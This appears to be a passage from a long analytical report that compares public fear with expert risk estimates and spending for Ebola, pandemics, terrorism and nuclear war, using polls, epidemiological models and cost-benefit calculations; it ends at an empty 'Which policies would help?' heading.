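*Public Understanding of Ebola Risks* (Fischhoff, Wong-Parodi and colleagues, 2018) presents evidence against the view that October 2014 was a panic based on ignorance. In early 2015, the researchers surveyed a representative sample of 3,447 US residents about their beliefs, feelings and behaviour. When scientists could estimate the answer to a question, such as how likely a patient was to die, respondents' judgements were broadly in line with the science. Respondents also wanted health officials to give them accurate information even if it was worrying.

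The survey came several months after the height of the scare, when people had had time to learn. The October polls are less encouraging. Although 93% of Americans told Economist/YouGov that contact with bodily fluids could transmit Ebola, 22% thought it could spread through the air, 25% through water and 26% through mosquito bites. And 78% thought an infected person could pass it on by sneezing. Experts also reject this, but the mistake is understandable because saliva and mucus are bodily fluids.

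Even perfect knowledge would not determine how much worry is appropriate. A person can know that Ebola rarely spreads outside hospitals and households and still be frightened by a disease that kills half the people who catch it. YouGov's *A fifth of Americans are 'very worried' about personally contracting Ebola* found that 20% were very worried about getting Ebola and 22% about getting cancer. The poll asked only about worry. Such similar figures would be absurd as estimates of personal risk and a bad guide to health spending.

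In October 2014, 65% of Americans wanted to bar entry to people who had recently been in the affected countries, and 71% wanted to quarantine health workers who had treated an Ebola patient. The Obama administration relied on screening instead of a general ban. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted entry, and later stopped even US citizens from flying home within 21 days of being in the DRC. Public health experts quoted in CIDRAP's *People with Ebola pose little risk to public in US, experts say* saw no scientific basis for banning people just because they had visited an affected country. US border rules were therefore stricter in the year when Americans appeared less worried, which counts against the idea that governments simply follow public fear.

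### Why Ebola is unlikely to cause a global pandemic

An outbreak grows when each infected person infects, on average, more than one other person. The basic reproduction number, *R*₀, is this average in a population with no immunity and no control measures. Researchers with the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated it at about 1.7 to 2.0 in the three worst-affected West African countries in 2014. Pandemic influenza often has a similar *R*₀, so this number alone doesn't explain why Ebola is easier to stop.

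The more important difference is when people become infectious. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, showed that control depends heavily on how much transmission happens before symptoms appear. Let θ be that share. Suppose health workers isolate everybody as soon as they develop symptoms, and isolation prevents a fraction ε of the infections that would have followed. In a simplified version of the model, the average number of people each patient infects becomes

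R = R₀ × [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)].

The outbreak shrinks when *R* is below 1. People with Ebola don't transmit the virus before they have symptoms, so θ is zero. If *R*₀ is 2, isolation has to prevent more than half of infections. For a virus with the same *R*₀ but with 40% of transmission before symptoms, which is within the range that Fraser and colleagues gave for influenza, isolation has to prevent more than 83% of the infections that would occur after symptoms start. If half of transmission comes before symptoms, even perfect isolation of sick people can't make the outbreak shrink.

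The timing of contagion also makes Ebola less likely to cause a pandemic. The tropical disease specialist Peter Hotez told CIDRAP that patients become most contagious late in the illness, when they are usually in hospital or too weak to leave home. Relatives and health workers face most of the danger. Duncan shared a small apartment with his family before he went into hospital, and none of them developed the disease.

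The 2026 Ebola cases in Nairobi show how control can work. A man who had travelled from the DRC died there in an isolation unit. Eight of his relatives, carers and other close contacts caught the virus, but all were already in quarantine when they were diagnosed, and Kenya reported no spread in the wider community.

Ebola is much harder to control in the eastern DRC, where armed conflict, distrust and attacks on health workers disrupt the response. Health workers followed up 79% to 84% of patients' contacts each week in the autumn, below the target of 95%. Ebola's biology makes an outbreak stoppable in principle, but only if health workers can find the contacts and isolate the sick. A disease that is unlikely to cause a global pandemic can still kill thousands of people in places without those services.

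Specialists have also sometimes been too alarmed about Ebola. In September 2014, CDC modellers projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases by the following January if nothing changed. The outbreak ended with about 2% as many cases. The projection was a warning about inaction rather than a forecast, and the international response grew quickly after it, but many readers probably remembered only the 1.4 million. Also in September 2014, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm raised the possibility in *The New York Times* that the virus might mutate to spread through the air. In 2026 he told CIDRAP that there was no evidence of airborne spread.

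Most specialists think respiratory viruses are more likely than Ebola to cause a pandemic. In a survey published in 2024 by researchers in the European vaccine network VACCELERATE, 187 infectious disease experts ranked the pathogens most likely to cause the next one. Influenza came first for 57%, an unknown "Disease X" for 21%, the virus that causes Covid-19 for 15%, and Ebola for only 1% or 2%. The ranking doesn't measure how much harm an Ebola outbreak might do to people in Africa.

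### How likely is another pandemic?

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) estimated how often pandemics happen by extrapolating from a record of epidemics since 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year relative to world population, and found that the intensities followed a heavy-tailed distribution. They put the chance of experiencing a pandemic like Covid-19 in one's lifetime at about 38%, and thought it might double in the coming decades as diseases pass more often from animals to people.

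That figure is difficult to convert to a yearly risk. Over a lifetime of 75 years, 38% corresponds to about 0.6% a year, but Duke University's announcement of the study gave about 2% a year, which would come to 78% over 75 years. Metabiota, a company that modelled epidemics, produced a higher estimate for the Center for Global Development in 2021. It simulated many possible outbreaks and put the risk of a pandemic at least as deadly as Covid-19 at 2.5% to 3.3% a year, or 47% to 57% over 25 years.

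These estimates differ by a factor of about five, but even the lowest is too high to ignore. They also have different weaknesses. The historical record comes mostly from a world without modern medicine, air travel or factory farming, while the simulations depend on assumptions about how new viruses emerge and how well governments respond.

Neither approach helps much with epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of these. According to its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI systems could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Over 25 years,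 those yearly risks come to about 7% and 31%.

Most of the specialists didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in the spring of 2025, so the higher estimate applied by the time the study appeared. The specialists thought safeguards on AI models, combined with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

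The 0.3% starting point is uncertain. Many virologists suspect that the influenza pandemic of 1977, which killed around 700,000 people, began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. If so, there has been at least one such epidemic in roughly the past 80 years, a rate of more than 1% a year. One event is very weak evidence, but it suggests that 0.3% isn't obviously too high.

### Money before and after outbreaks

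Before Ebola reached Dallas, federal grants to prepare US hospitals for emergencies had fallen from about $515 million in 2004 to $255 million in 2014. On 5 November 2014, the day after the midterms, President Obama asked Congress for $6.2 billion in emergency Ebola funding. Congress approved $5.4 billion in December for the response in West Africa, for American hospitals, for vaccines, and for laboratories and disease surveillance in other poor countries.

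Public fear probably helped persuade Congress to spend money on Ebola. YouGov found that Americans were more willing to spend on Ebola after the first US case than before it. In October 2014, 43% wanted more spending on Ebola research and 5% wanted less. But the death toll in West Africa was also a strong reason to act, and the polls can't show what Congress would have approved if Duncan had not traveled to the US.

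The Ebola money did not last. In 2016 the government moved $510 million of it to fight Zika, a virus spread by mosquitoes, while Congress delayed a separate request for Zika funding. By early 2018 the five-year funds for work overseas were running out, and the CDC prepared to scale back its outbreak prevention in 39 of 49 countries. That year the Trump administration proposed cancelling $252 million of unspent Ebola money, but withdrew the proposal after the DRC reported a new outbreak.

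Covid-19 produced a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Congress approved about $4.6 trillion for relief and recovery, most of it to support households, businesses and state governments. In 2022 President Biden asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not approve it.

By a rough calculation, that missed opportunity may have been large. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting lost output and the value of lives and health. At Metabiota's 2.5% to 3.3% a year, the expected loss from another such pandemic is about $400 billion to $530 billion a year. Biden's plan would have cost about $18 billion a year, so it would have paid for itself if it reduced the expected loss by about 3% to 4%. At the lowest yearly risk, 0.6%, it would have needed to reduce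 the loss by about 18%, which is much harder but might be possible with faster vaccines.

In March 2025 the US health department cancelled about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants, which state and local health departments were using for disease surveillance and other work. It justified the cuts by saying that the pandemic was over, but courts blocked some of them. In August it began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million in total, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind the Covid-19 vaccines that were developed fastest. The administration also closed USAID, the government's foreign aid agency, and completed the country's withdrawal from the WHO in January 2026.

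When Ebola returned in 2026, emergency money came quickly, and by July the State Department had announced $270 million for the response. That was a twentieth of the 2014 appropriation, but the two figures cover different things and come from different stages of an outbreak. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) concluded that US response funding was on par with earlier outbreaks or even faster. Its conclusions about the effects of eliminating USAID were less certain. Money can arrive within weeks, but experienced staff and working relationships with foreign health ministries take years to replace.

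The public's view of these cuts depends on how the question is asked. The Rockefeller Foundation's *As Ebola Surges, 3 in 4 Americans Back Restoring U.S. Aid* (2026) reported strong support for restoring aid to fight the disease. In KFF's poll, taken around the same time, only 40% said the government was not doing enough to fight the outbreak in Africa, and 42% were unsure. Many people with no opinion on the current response may still support more aid when a pollster suggests it.

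KFF also asked whether the government was better prepared for a pandemic than in 2020. The share who thought it was less prepared rose from 26% in January 2025 to 40% in June 2026. Among Democrats, the share rose by 40 percentage points, to 67%. Republicans moved the other way, and 56% of them thought the country was now more prepared.

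## Does terrorism get more fear and money than its risk warrants?

The US government let its Ebola funding run out within a few years, but it kept most of the security spending it added after 11 September 2001 (9/11), when al-Qaeda hijackers crashed four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. By 2009 the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks. Public worry about terrorism has also lasted.

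### Worry and deaths since 2001

Gallup has asked Americans since 1995 how worried they are that they or someone in their family will become a victim of terrorism. The shares below (Gallup, 2026) combine people who were "very" and "somewhat" worried.

| Poll | Worried | Recent event |
|---|---|---|
| April 1995 | 42% | Oklahoma City bombing |
| April 2000 | 24% | |
| 11 September 2001 | 58% | 9/11 |
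| Early October 2001 | 59% | |
| Late November 2001 | 35% | |
| January 2004 | 28% | |
| July 2005 | 47% | London bombings |
| December 2015 | 51% | San Bernardino shooting |
| August 2021 | 36% | |
| August 2026 | 37% | |

Gallup changed the wording slightly in some years, which may account for a few points but not for a jump from 24% to 58%. Worry rises after an attack, then falls within months, but it has never returned to its 2000 level.

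In October 2001, 46% of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem. By June 2009 only 1% did, according to Gallup's *Americans' Worry About Terrorism Nears 5-Year Low*, although 36% still worried about becoming victims of it.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 3,577 people murdered by terrorists on US soil from 1975 to 2025. Its *Politically Motivated Killers* puts an American's yearly risk of being murdered by a terrorist at about 1 in 4 million, compared with 1 in 14,000 for other kinds of murder. But 9/11 accounts for 2,979 of the deaths and the Oklahoma City bombing for 168. All the other attacks killed 430 people in 51 years, about eight a year. The rate from 2023 to 2025 was about 1.7 times that average, partly because a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. It was still lower than the rate from 2014 to 2019.

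In the European Union, religiously inspired attacks killed 4 people in 2014, 150 in 2015, 135 in 2016 and 62 in 2017, according to EU Reporter. Jihadist attacks killed 13 people in 2018 and 10 in 2019, according to CDE Almería's *Terrorism decreases in the EU in 2019* (2020). Terrorism of all kinds killed 21 people in 2020, according to Agence Europe's *Latest Europol report reveals terrorism killed 21 people in EU in 2020* (2021), and 6 in 2025, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026).

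Percentage increases can sound alarming when the underlying numbers are small. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026) reports that terrorism deaths in the West rose by 280% in 2025, from about 15 to 57. Terrorism killed 5,582 people worldwide that year.

None of this proves that the 37% of Americans who worry are mistaken, because Gallup didn't ask them for a probability, and its question covered their whole family with no time limit. At 1 in 4 million a year, the chance that terrorists kill at least one member of a family of ten over fifty years is about 1 in 8,000. The chance that someone other than a terrorist murders one of them is about 1 in 28. Spending is easier to judge than worry, because we can compare its cost with the losses it prevents.

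### What the spending would have to prevent

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart made that comparison for the United States in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), starting with the cost. Federal homeland security spending was $50 billion a year higher in 2009 than in 2001, in 2010 dollars. Extra intelligence work cost about $15 billion, and state and local governments spent about $10 billion more. The total of $75 billion leaves out private security, the time passengers lose at airports, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

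They then estimate the loss from a successful attack, including deaths and indirect damage. A small attack, like the attempted car bombing in Times Square in 2010, might cost $100 million. The London bombings of 2005 cost at most $5 billion, 9/11 cost about $200 billion, and a nuclear explosion in Manhattan might cost $5 trillion.

The last input is the share of the risk that the spending removes. Mueller and Stewart assume that older security measures and public vigilance remove 50%, and that the added spending removes another 45%. They have no measurement of this share and chose a high figure to favour the spending. The benefit is then

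benefit = attacks per year without protection × loss per attack × share of risk removed.

Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the break-even number of attacks. For small attacks it is

$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) ≈ 1,667 a year.

This is the number of attacks that would succeed each year without any protection. On Mueller and Stewart's assumptions, the older measures and vigilance would stop about 833 of them, the added spending would stop 750, and 83 would still succeed. The added spending therefore has to stop about two small attacks a day to pay for itself.

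| Loss per attack | Attacks without protection | Attacks the added spending must stop |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $5 billion | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| $200 billion | 5 in 6 years | 3 in 8 years |
| $5 trillion | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 67 years |

The last column is the cost divided by the loss, so it doesn't depend on the 45%. Even if a small attack did ten times as much damage as Mueller and Stewart assume, the spending would have to stop 75 such attacks a year to justify its cost.

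The result is an average over the whole budget, and Mueller and Stewart accept that particular measures may be worth their cost. Their figures are also old. But for attacks like those in the West since 2001, the gap is so large that moderate errors in the inputs would not close it.

### How much could the largest attacks change the result?

The best reply to Mueller and Stewart is that deaths from terrorism are heavy-tailed, so the attacks of the past few decades may be a poor guide to the expected loss. Time's *Why We Shouldn't Exaggerate the Scale of Terrorism* gives an American's yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack as 1 in 4 million since 1970, but only 1 in 50 million since 9/11. The first figure is more than twelve times the second, mainly because it includes the 9/11 attacks.

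In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked how surprising 9/11 was. They took records of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, removed 9/11, and fitted curves to the death tolls of the larger attacks, usually those with at least ten deaths. They then resampled the records 10,000 times. For each sample, they refitted the curves and calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths, the reported toll in New York.

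| Curve | Chance over 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

In the second row, any one deadly attack has about a 0.000027 chance of being as large as 9/11. Multiplying by 13,274 attacks gives an expected 0.36 attacks of that size, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30%. On these estimates 9/11 was unlikely, but not extraordinarily so, even though the next-largest attack in the records killed about 500 people.

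Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 from 2012 to 2021. They put it at 19% to 46% if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year worldwide, as in 2007. Their estimate was 4% to 12% with 400 attacks a year and 64% to 94% with 10,000.

A decade without such an attack is weak evidence that the risk is low. The power-law estimates put the chance of such a decade at 54% with 2,000 deadly attacks a year and 88% with 400, so it is only about 1.6 times as likely with one-fifth as many deadly attacks. The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 2,944 terrorist incidents in 2025, not all of them deadly, so the 2,000-attack forecast may still be a reasonable guide to the next decade.

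The method assumes that attacks are independent and that the process behind them stays the same. Statisticians questioned both the independence assumption and the modelling of rare events (Paddock 2013, *Editorial*). The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so a worldwide forecast that includes those wars is little help in estimating the risk in Ohio.

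Even so, we can use it to test how much the largest attacks matter. The highest of the 2,000-attack forecasts, 46% in ten years, corresponds to about 6% a year. Suppose every attack of this size would hit the United States and the added spending would stop them all. If each attack would cost $200 billion, the benefit is about $12 billion a year. But if the power law continues and losses rise in proportion to deaths, attacks at least as large as 9/11 average 3.5 times its size. That raises the benefit to about $43 billion a year, more than half the cost of the added spending.

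Those assumptions strongly favor the spending. Clauset and Woodard separately estimate a 22.5% chance over 40 years for economically developed countries, or about 0.6% a year. With the same loss per attack, the benefit falls to about $4 billion. The shape of the tail is also uncertain. For international attacks alone, the fitted power law is so heavy-tailed that the average loss is infinite unless something limits the size of an attack. The answer then depends less on the historical record than on what weapons terrorists could obtain.

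### Nuclear and biological terrorism

Guns and conventional bombs can't kill millions in one attack, but nuclear or biological weapons might. If a nuclear attack caused $5 trillion in losses, the added spending would pay for itself by preventing one such attack every 67 years. The median estimate in the informal Oxford poll was a 15% chance of nuclear terrorism killing at least a million people by 2100, which is equivalent to roughly one such attack every 570 years. On that estimate, nuclear terrorism alone would not justify the spending.

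Biological terrorism could make a bigger difference. If an attack cost the United States as much as Covid-19, about $16 trillion, stopping one every 213 years would justify the spending. The biosecurity specialists put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, or one in about 330 years, rising to 1.5%, or one in 67 years, with more capable AI. These figures include accidents and epidemics much smaller than Covid-19, so the risk of a deliberate attack on that scale must be lower, but it might still be high enough to justify a large budget.

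Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who fears a nuclear attack should spend money on preventing one. This is a good objection to using the worst cases to defend the whole budget, because airport screening does little to prevent an epidemic and guards at office buildings do little to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Even if the worst cases justify spending $75 billion a year on security, they may not justify how the United States spent it.

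### Did the spending keep deaths low?

Death tolls may be low because of the spending, in which case they aren't evidence against it. Clauset and Woodard's data, which contain only the attacks that security failed to prevent, have the same limitation. Europol warns against judging the threat only by the number of attacks or deaths.

European police do stop many attacks. Jihadists completed nine attacks in the EU in 2025, killing five people, and the authorities foiled another fifteen. If the foiled attacks had been equally deadly on average, they would have killed about eight more people. Some may have been meant to kill many more, and nobody can count the people who gave up before they made a plan. But this evidence doesn't suggest that police prevent thousands of deaths a year.

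Mueller and Stewart argue that the same is true of the United States. They think that even if every plot exposed there since 2001 had succeeded, the death toll would have been far below 3,000 a year. They also point out that passengers and crew stopped the men who tried to blow up airliners in 2001 and 2009, and that a street vendor reported the Times Square car bomb. None of these interventions required a new federal programme. Britain seems to face a greater internal threat than the United States, yet it spends proportionally less than half as much on homeland security. The spending could still have a large deterrent effect, but its supporters need better evidence than the absence of attacks.

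### Reassurance and political stability

Governments may also spend money on security to reassure people, which can be legitimate because fear is unpleasant and can stop people from travelling or going to public places. The Cato Institute's *Public Opinion and Counterterrorism Policy* argues that public fear was the main driver of the new measures after 9/11, and that calmer officials would not have reduced that fear much. If so, governments can't simply replace security spending with statements that the risk is low.

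The polls show little sign that the spending reassured people, though. The share of people worried about terrorism was 35% in late November 2001, before most of the new spending, and 37% in 2026. Confidence in the government's ability to protect people from terrorism fell from 88% just after 9/11 to 55%. Gallup's *Majority in U.S. Still Say 9/11 Permanently Altered How People Live* (2026) attributes much of the recent decline to partisanship. It found that 78% of Republicans were confident, but only 29% of Democrats. Worry might have been higher without the spending, but nobody has shown how much higher.

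Political stability is a stronger argument for the spending. Deaths are a poor measure of the harm from an assassination, and an attack can also lead to a war. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost the United States about $150 billion in 2009, twice the added spending on domestic security that year. If an attack and the war that followed cost $1 trillion, preventing one such attack every 13 years would pay for the added $75 billion a year.

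Mueller and Stewart answer that governments should avoid overreacting, and they have some evidence that this is politically possible. Ronald Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of them in 1983, and won re-election the next year. Spain and Britain responded to the train bombings of 2004 and 2005 mainly with police work. But a government can't guarantee that its successors will be as restrained, so the risk of a damaging war is still a reason to prevent attacks.

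### Deaths caused by fear

Fear can also kill people. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) suggested that after 9/11 some Americans drove long distances because they were afraid to fly, even though driving is more dangerous. He studied their travel as a response to dread, the quality of a hazard that feels uncontrollable, involuntary and deadly to many at once.

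Airline passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. Traffic on rural interstate highways had been growing by about 1% a year before the September 11 attacks, but grew by 5.2% in the last three months of 2001. Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the year after the attacks with the average for 1996 to 2000, after allowing for a slight rise earlier in 2001. He found 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 people who died on the four planes.

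Other estimates are higher. *Perception of Risk and Terrorism-Related Behavior Change* cites 2,170. But nobody can directly observe which drivers would otherwise have flown. The comment *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* argues that Gigerenzer's original 2004 study could not properly test his hypothesis. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. Here, national totals can't show that the people who avoided planes were the ones who died on the roads.

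The timing of the extra crashes also doesn't fit well with the extra driving. There were about 106 extra fatal crashes a month in the last three months of 2001, but about 132 a month in the next nine, when the increase in rural interstate traffic was shrinking. Deaths per mile rose too, so extra driving can't explain all of the increase in deaths. Stress may have made people drive less safely, and slower airport security may have discouraged some people from flying even if they weren't afraid. Fear of flying plausibly killed hundreds of people, but the figure of 1,595 is much less certain than its precision suggests.

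The effect of avoiding a feared form of travel also depends on people's alternatives. After bombers killed about 200 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* found no resulting increase in road deaths. Spain had fewer cars per person than the United States, and its highway traffic fell after the attack.

Security measures, like fear, can cause deaths by leading people to drive instead of fly. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport delays and costs lead to 500 or more extra road deaths a year. If that is right, the measures responsible have to prevent at least 500 deaths a year to avoid a net loss of life.

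### What the verdict depends on

For small and medium-sized attacks, the added US spending was almost certainly too high. To be worth its cost, it would have had to stop hundreds of small attacks a year, or more than a dozen on the scale of the London bombings, and there is no good evidence that it did either.

The conclusion about total spending is less certain, because it depends on the chance of an attack far worse than 9/11, how much the spending reduces that chance, and whether a large attack would lead to another war. Someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is around 1% a year, and that the money could prevent half of such attacks, can reasonably defend a budget of $75 billion. They would still have to explain why so much of it should go to protecting airports and buildings.

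The claim that people are too afraid of terrorism also assumes that worry should be proportional to expected deaths. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* disputes this, arguing that people who react more strongly to 100 deaths at once than to 10 a year for ten years are not necessarily biased.

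## How do public and expert views of nuclear war compare?

In 2025, more Americans feared that Russia would use nuclear weapons than feared a terrorist attack. Specialists also rate nuclear war among the most likely causes of a global catastrophe, yet private donors give only tens of millions of dollars a year to prevent it.

### Fear and expectation since 2022

Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, YouGov asked Americans how likely their country was to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and 34% thought it very or fairly likely. By late 2025 the share was 46%, according to YouGov's *Most Democrats and one third of Republicans think it's likely the US*. But the share concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war did not rise. It was 69% in March 2022 and 65% in the later poll.

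*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) cites a much steeper rise in expectation, from 34% to 67% by February 2024. But the 67% comes from Statista, a data company, not YouGov. If both sources are right, the share then fell by 21 points before the end of 2025. It seems at least as likely that the gap reflects a difference between the surveys.

Fear that particular countries will use nuclear weapons has fallen since 2024. The figures in the first column below come from Chapman University's *Corruption, Nuclear Threats, and Economic Instability Dominate National Fears in 2024* (2024), except the figure for Iran, which comes from the university's *Fears Compared Wave 11*.

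| Afraid or very afraid of | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia using nuclear weapons | 55.8% | 53.7% | 47.3% or less |
| North Korea using nuclear weapons | 55.0% | 49.8% | 47.3% or less |
| Iran using nuclear weapons | 52.3% | 48.0% | 47.3% or less |
| US involvement in another world war | 55.0% | 55.3% | 58.0% |

The 2026 figures are upper limits because the top ten fears reported by カラパイア included no nuclear item, and the tenth scored 47.3%. This assumes that Chapman still asked about all three countries. It did ask about Iran, which Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) places in roughly the top 25.

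Fear of Iranian nuclear use did not rise, which is surprising because Chapman questioned people in April 2026, after the United States had gone to war with Iran. One possible reason is that people came to doubt how close Iran had been to having a weapon. In a Napolitan News Service (2026) poll of registered voters that month, 54% thought Iran had probably been close to having a nuclear weapon and a missile that could reach the United States, down 9 points from when the war began.

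In a February poll, American, Canadian, British and French respondents thought a world war within five years was more likely than not (Ross 2026, *Western countries see World War III coming*).

Concern about nuclear programmes has been steadier. The polling partnership AP-NORC (2026) has asked Americans about North Korea's nuclear programme since 2019, and the share who were extremely or very concerned has stayed between 45% and 54%. It rose from 45% to 51% in the month after Russia invaded Ukraine. The rise is barely more than sampling error could explain, but it may mean that one nuclear threat makes people more worried about others.

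### What specialists forecast in 2024

Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the largest survey so far of nuclear specialists' forecasts. They asked for the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, a century after Hiroshima. They defined a catastrophe as one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons that kill more than 10 million people within five years, a much lower threshold than the 800 million deaths in the institute's 2022 tournament.

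The researchers recruited experts by emailing 514 specialists and advertising through professional networks. Experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. 110 experts took part, along with 41 superforecasters. A quarter of the experts were born in the United States and 15% in Pakistan, but very few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys. For comparison, the researchers also surveyed 401 members of the public, whom they had originally recruited through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in subjects such as world news.

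| Group | Median chance by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.24% |
| Public sample | 10% | 1–35% | 0.50% |

The public sample had the highest median estimate, but the groups' estimates overlapped a great deal. A quarter of the experts gave 18.5% or more, and a quarter of the public gave 1% or less. The public median was closer in ratio to the expert median than the superforecaster median was. Because the public sample was not representative and the experts had volunteered, even the order of the public and expert medians could be different in the wider population.

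YouGov's 46% can't be compared with these figures because it is a share of people, not a probability. The word "likely" is also vague. Williams and colleagues mention a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

The superforecasters' 1% is also hard to reconcile with a 2022 superforecaster panel's median of about 1.8% for a nuclear war that killed more than 10% of humanity by 2050. Moving the deadline to 2045 should lower that figure only to about 1.5%. A war that kills 10 million people must be at least as likely as one that kills 800 million, so the newer estimate should be at least about 1.5%. The two panels had different members, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but the mismatch suggests that these medians could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

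### From a yearly risk to a risk over decades

Suppose the risk is the same every year. If *p* is the yearly probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The experts' 5% covers about 21 years, so their implied yearly risk is 1 − 0.95^(1/21), or about 0.24%. Over 50 years this becomes 1 − 0.9976^50, or about 11%, and over a century about 22%. The superforecasters' figure comes to 2.4% over 50 years and 4.7% over a century. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons*, written before the study's release, put the yearly risk between the two groups' medians, at 0.092%, which is about 9% over a century.

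Nuclear risk varies over time and was higher in October 1962 than in October 1992. These variations barely change the total risk over a century if the average stays the same, but a lasting change in the average matters much more. For example, if the yearly risk started at the experts' estimate and halved after 2045, the total risk over the century from 2024 would be about 14% instead of 22%.

The record since 1945 can't show which group is right. The chance of going 81 years without a nuclear catastrophe would be 82% at the experts' estimate of yearly risk, 96% at the superforecasters', and 67% even at the public sample's estimate of 0.5%.

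### Crises, near misses and escalation

Martin Hellman built his causal model of nuclear war in 2008 from the rate of crises and the chances of escalation. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a major crisis between Washington and Moscow, a rate of 6% a year. He then assumed that a third of such events would grow into something like the Cuban missile crisis, that 10% to 50% of those crises would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that 10% to 50% of those uses would lead to full-scale war. The low and high results are

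0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02% a year

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% a year.

The range includes the medians of both the experts and the superforecasters. All its uncertainty comes from the last two steps, for which there is almost no data.

Near misses provide some evidence about those steps, but it points both ways. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The incident shows that warning systems fail and also that people can catch the failure. An analyst who thinks Petrov was lucky will put the chance of escalation much higher than one who thinks most officers would have done the same. Participants in the 2022 tournament also struggled to choose a base rate for such a rare event, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*

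To study escalation, Williams and colleagues asked how particular events before 2030 would change each person's forecast. The table shows the median answers, with "conflict" defined as at least 500 deaths in a year.

| Event by 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
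| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| India–Pakistan conflict | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Russia–US conflict | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Nuclear attack launched on a false warning | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |

A war between Russia and the United States would raise the experts' forecast more than a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would, but they thought the invasion five times as likely. Scenarios in which China invades Taiwan account for about 2.9 percentage points of the experts' 5% forecast (25% × 2.3 × 5%), while those with a Russia–US war account for only about 0.8.

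The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the experts' estimate of a 5% risk by 2045. If a deliberate attack multiplies that risk by four, the median expert thinks the chance of a catastrophe after such an attack is 20%. Multiplying by the 1% chance of an attack gives 0.2%. The same calculation for a false warning also gives about 0.2%, so the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 should be roughly 0.4%, or 0.07% a year. To reach 5% by 2045, the yearly risk would have to rise more than fourfold after 2030. Some experts may expect that, and multiplying medians can give misleading results when a few people give very high answers. But the experts may also be giving a higher overall risk than their estimates for the separate events support.

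### Which policies would help?

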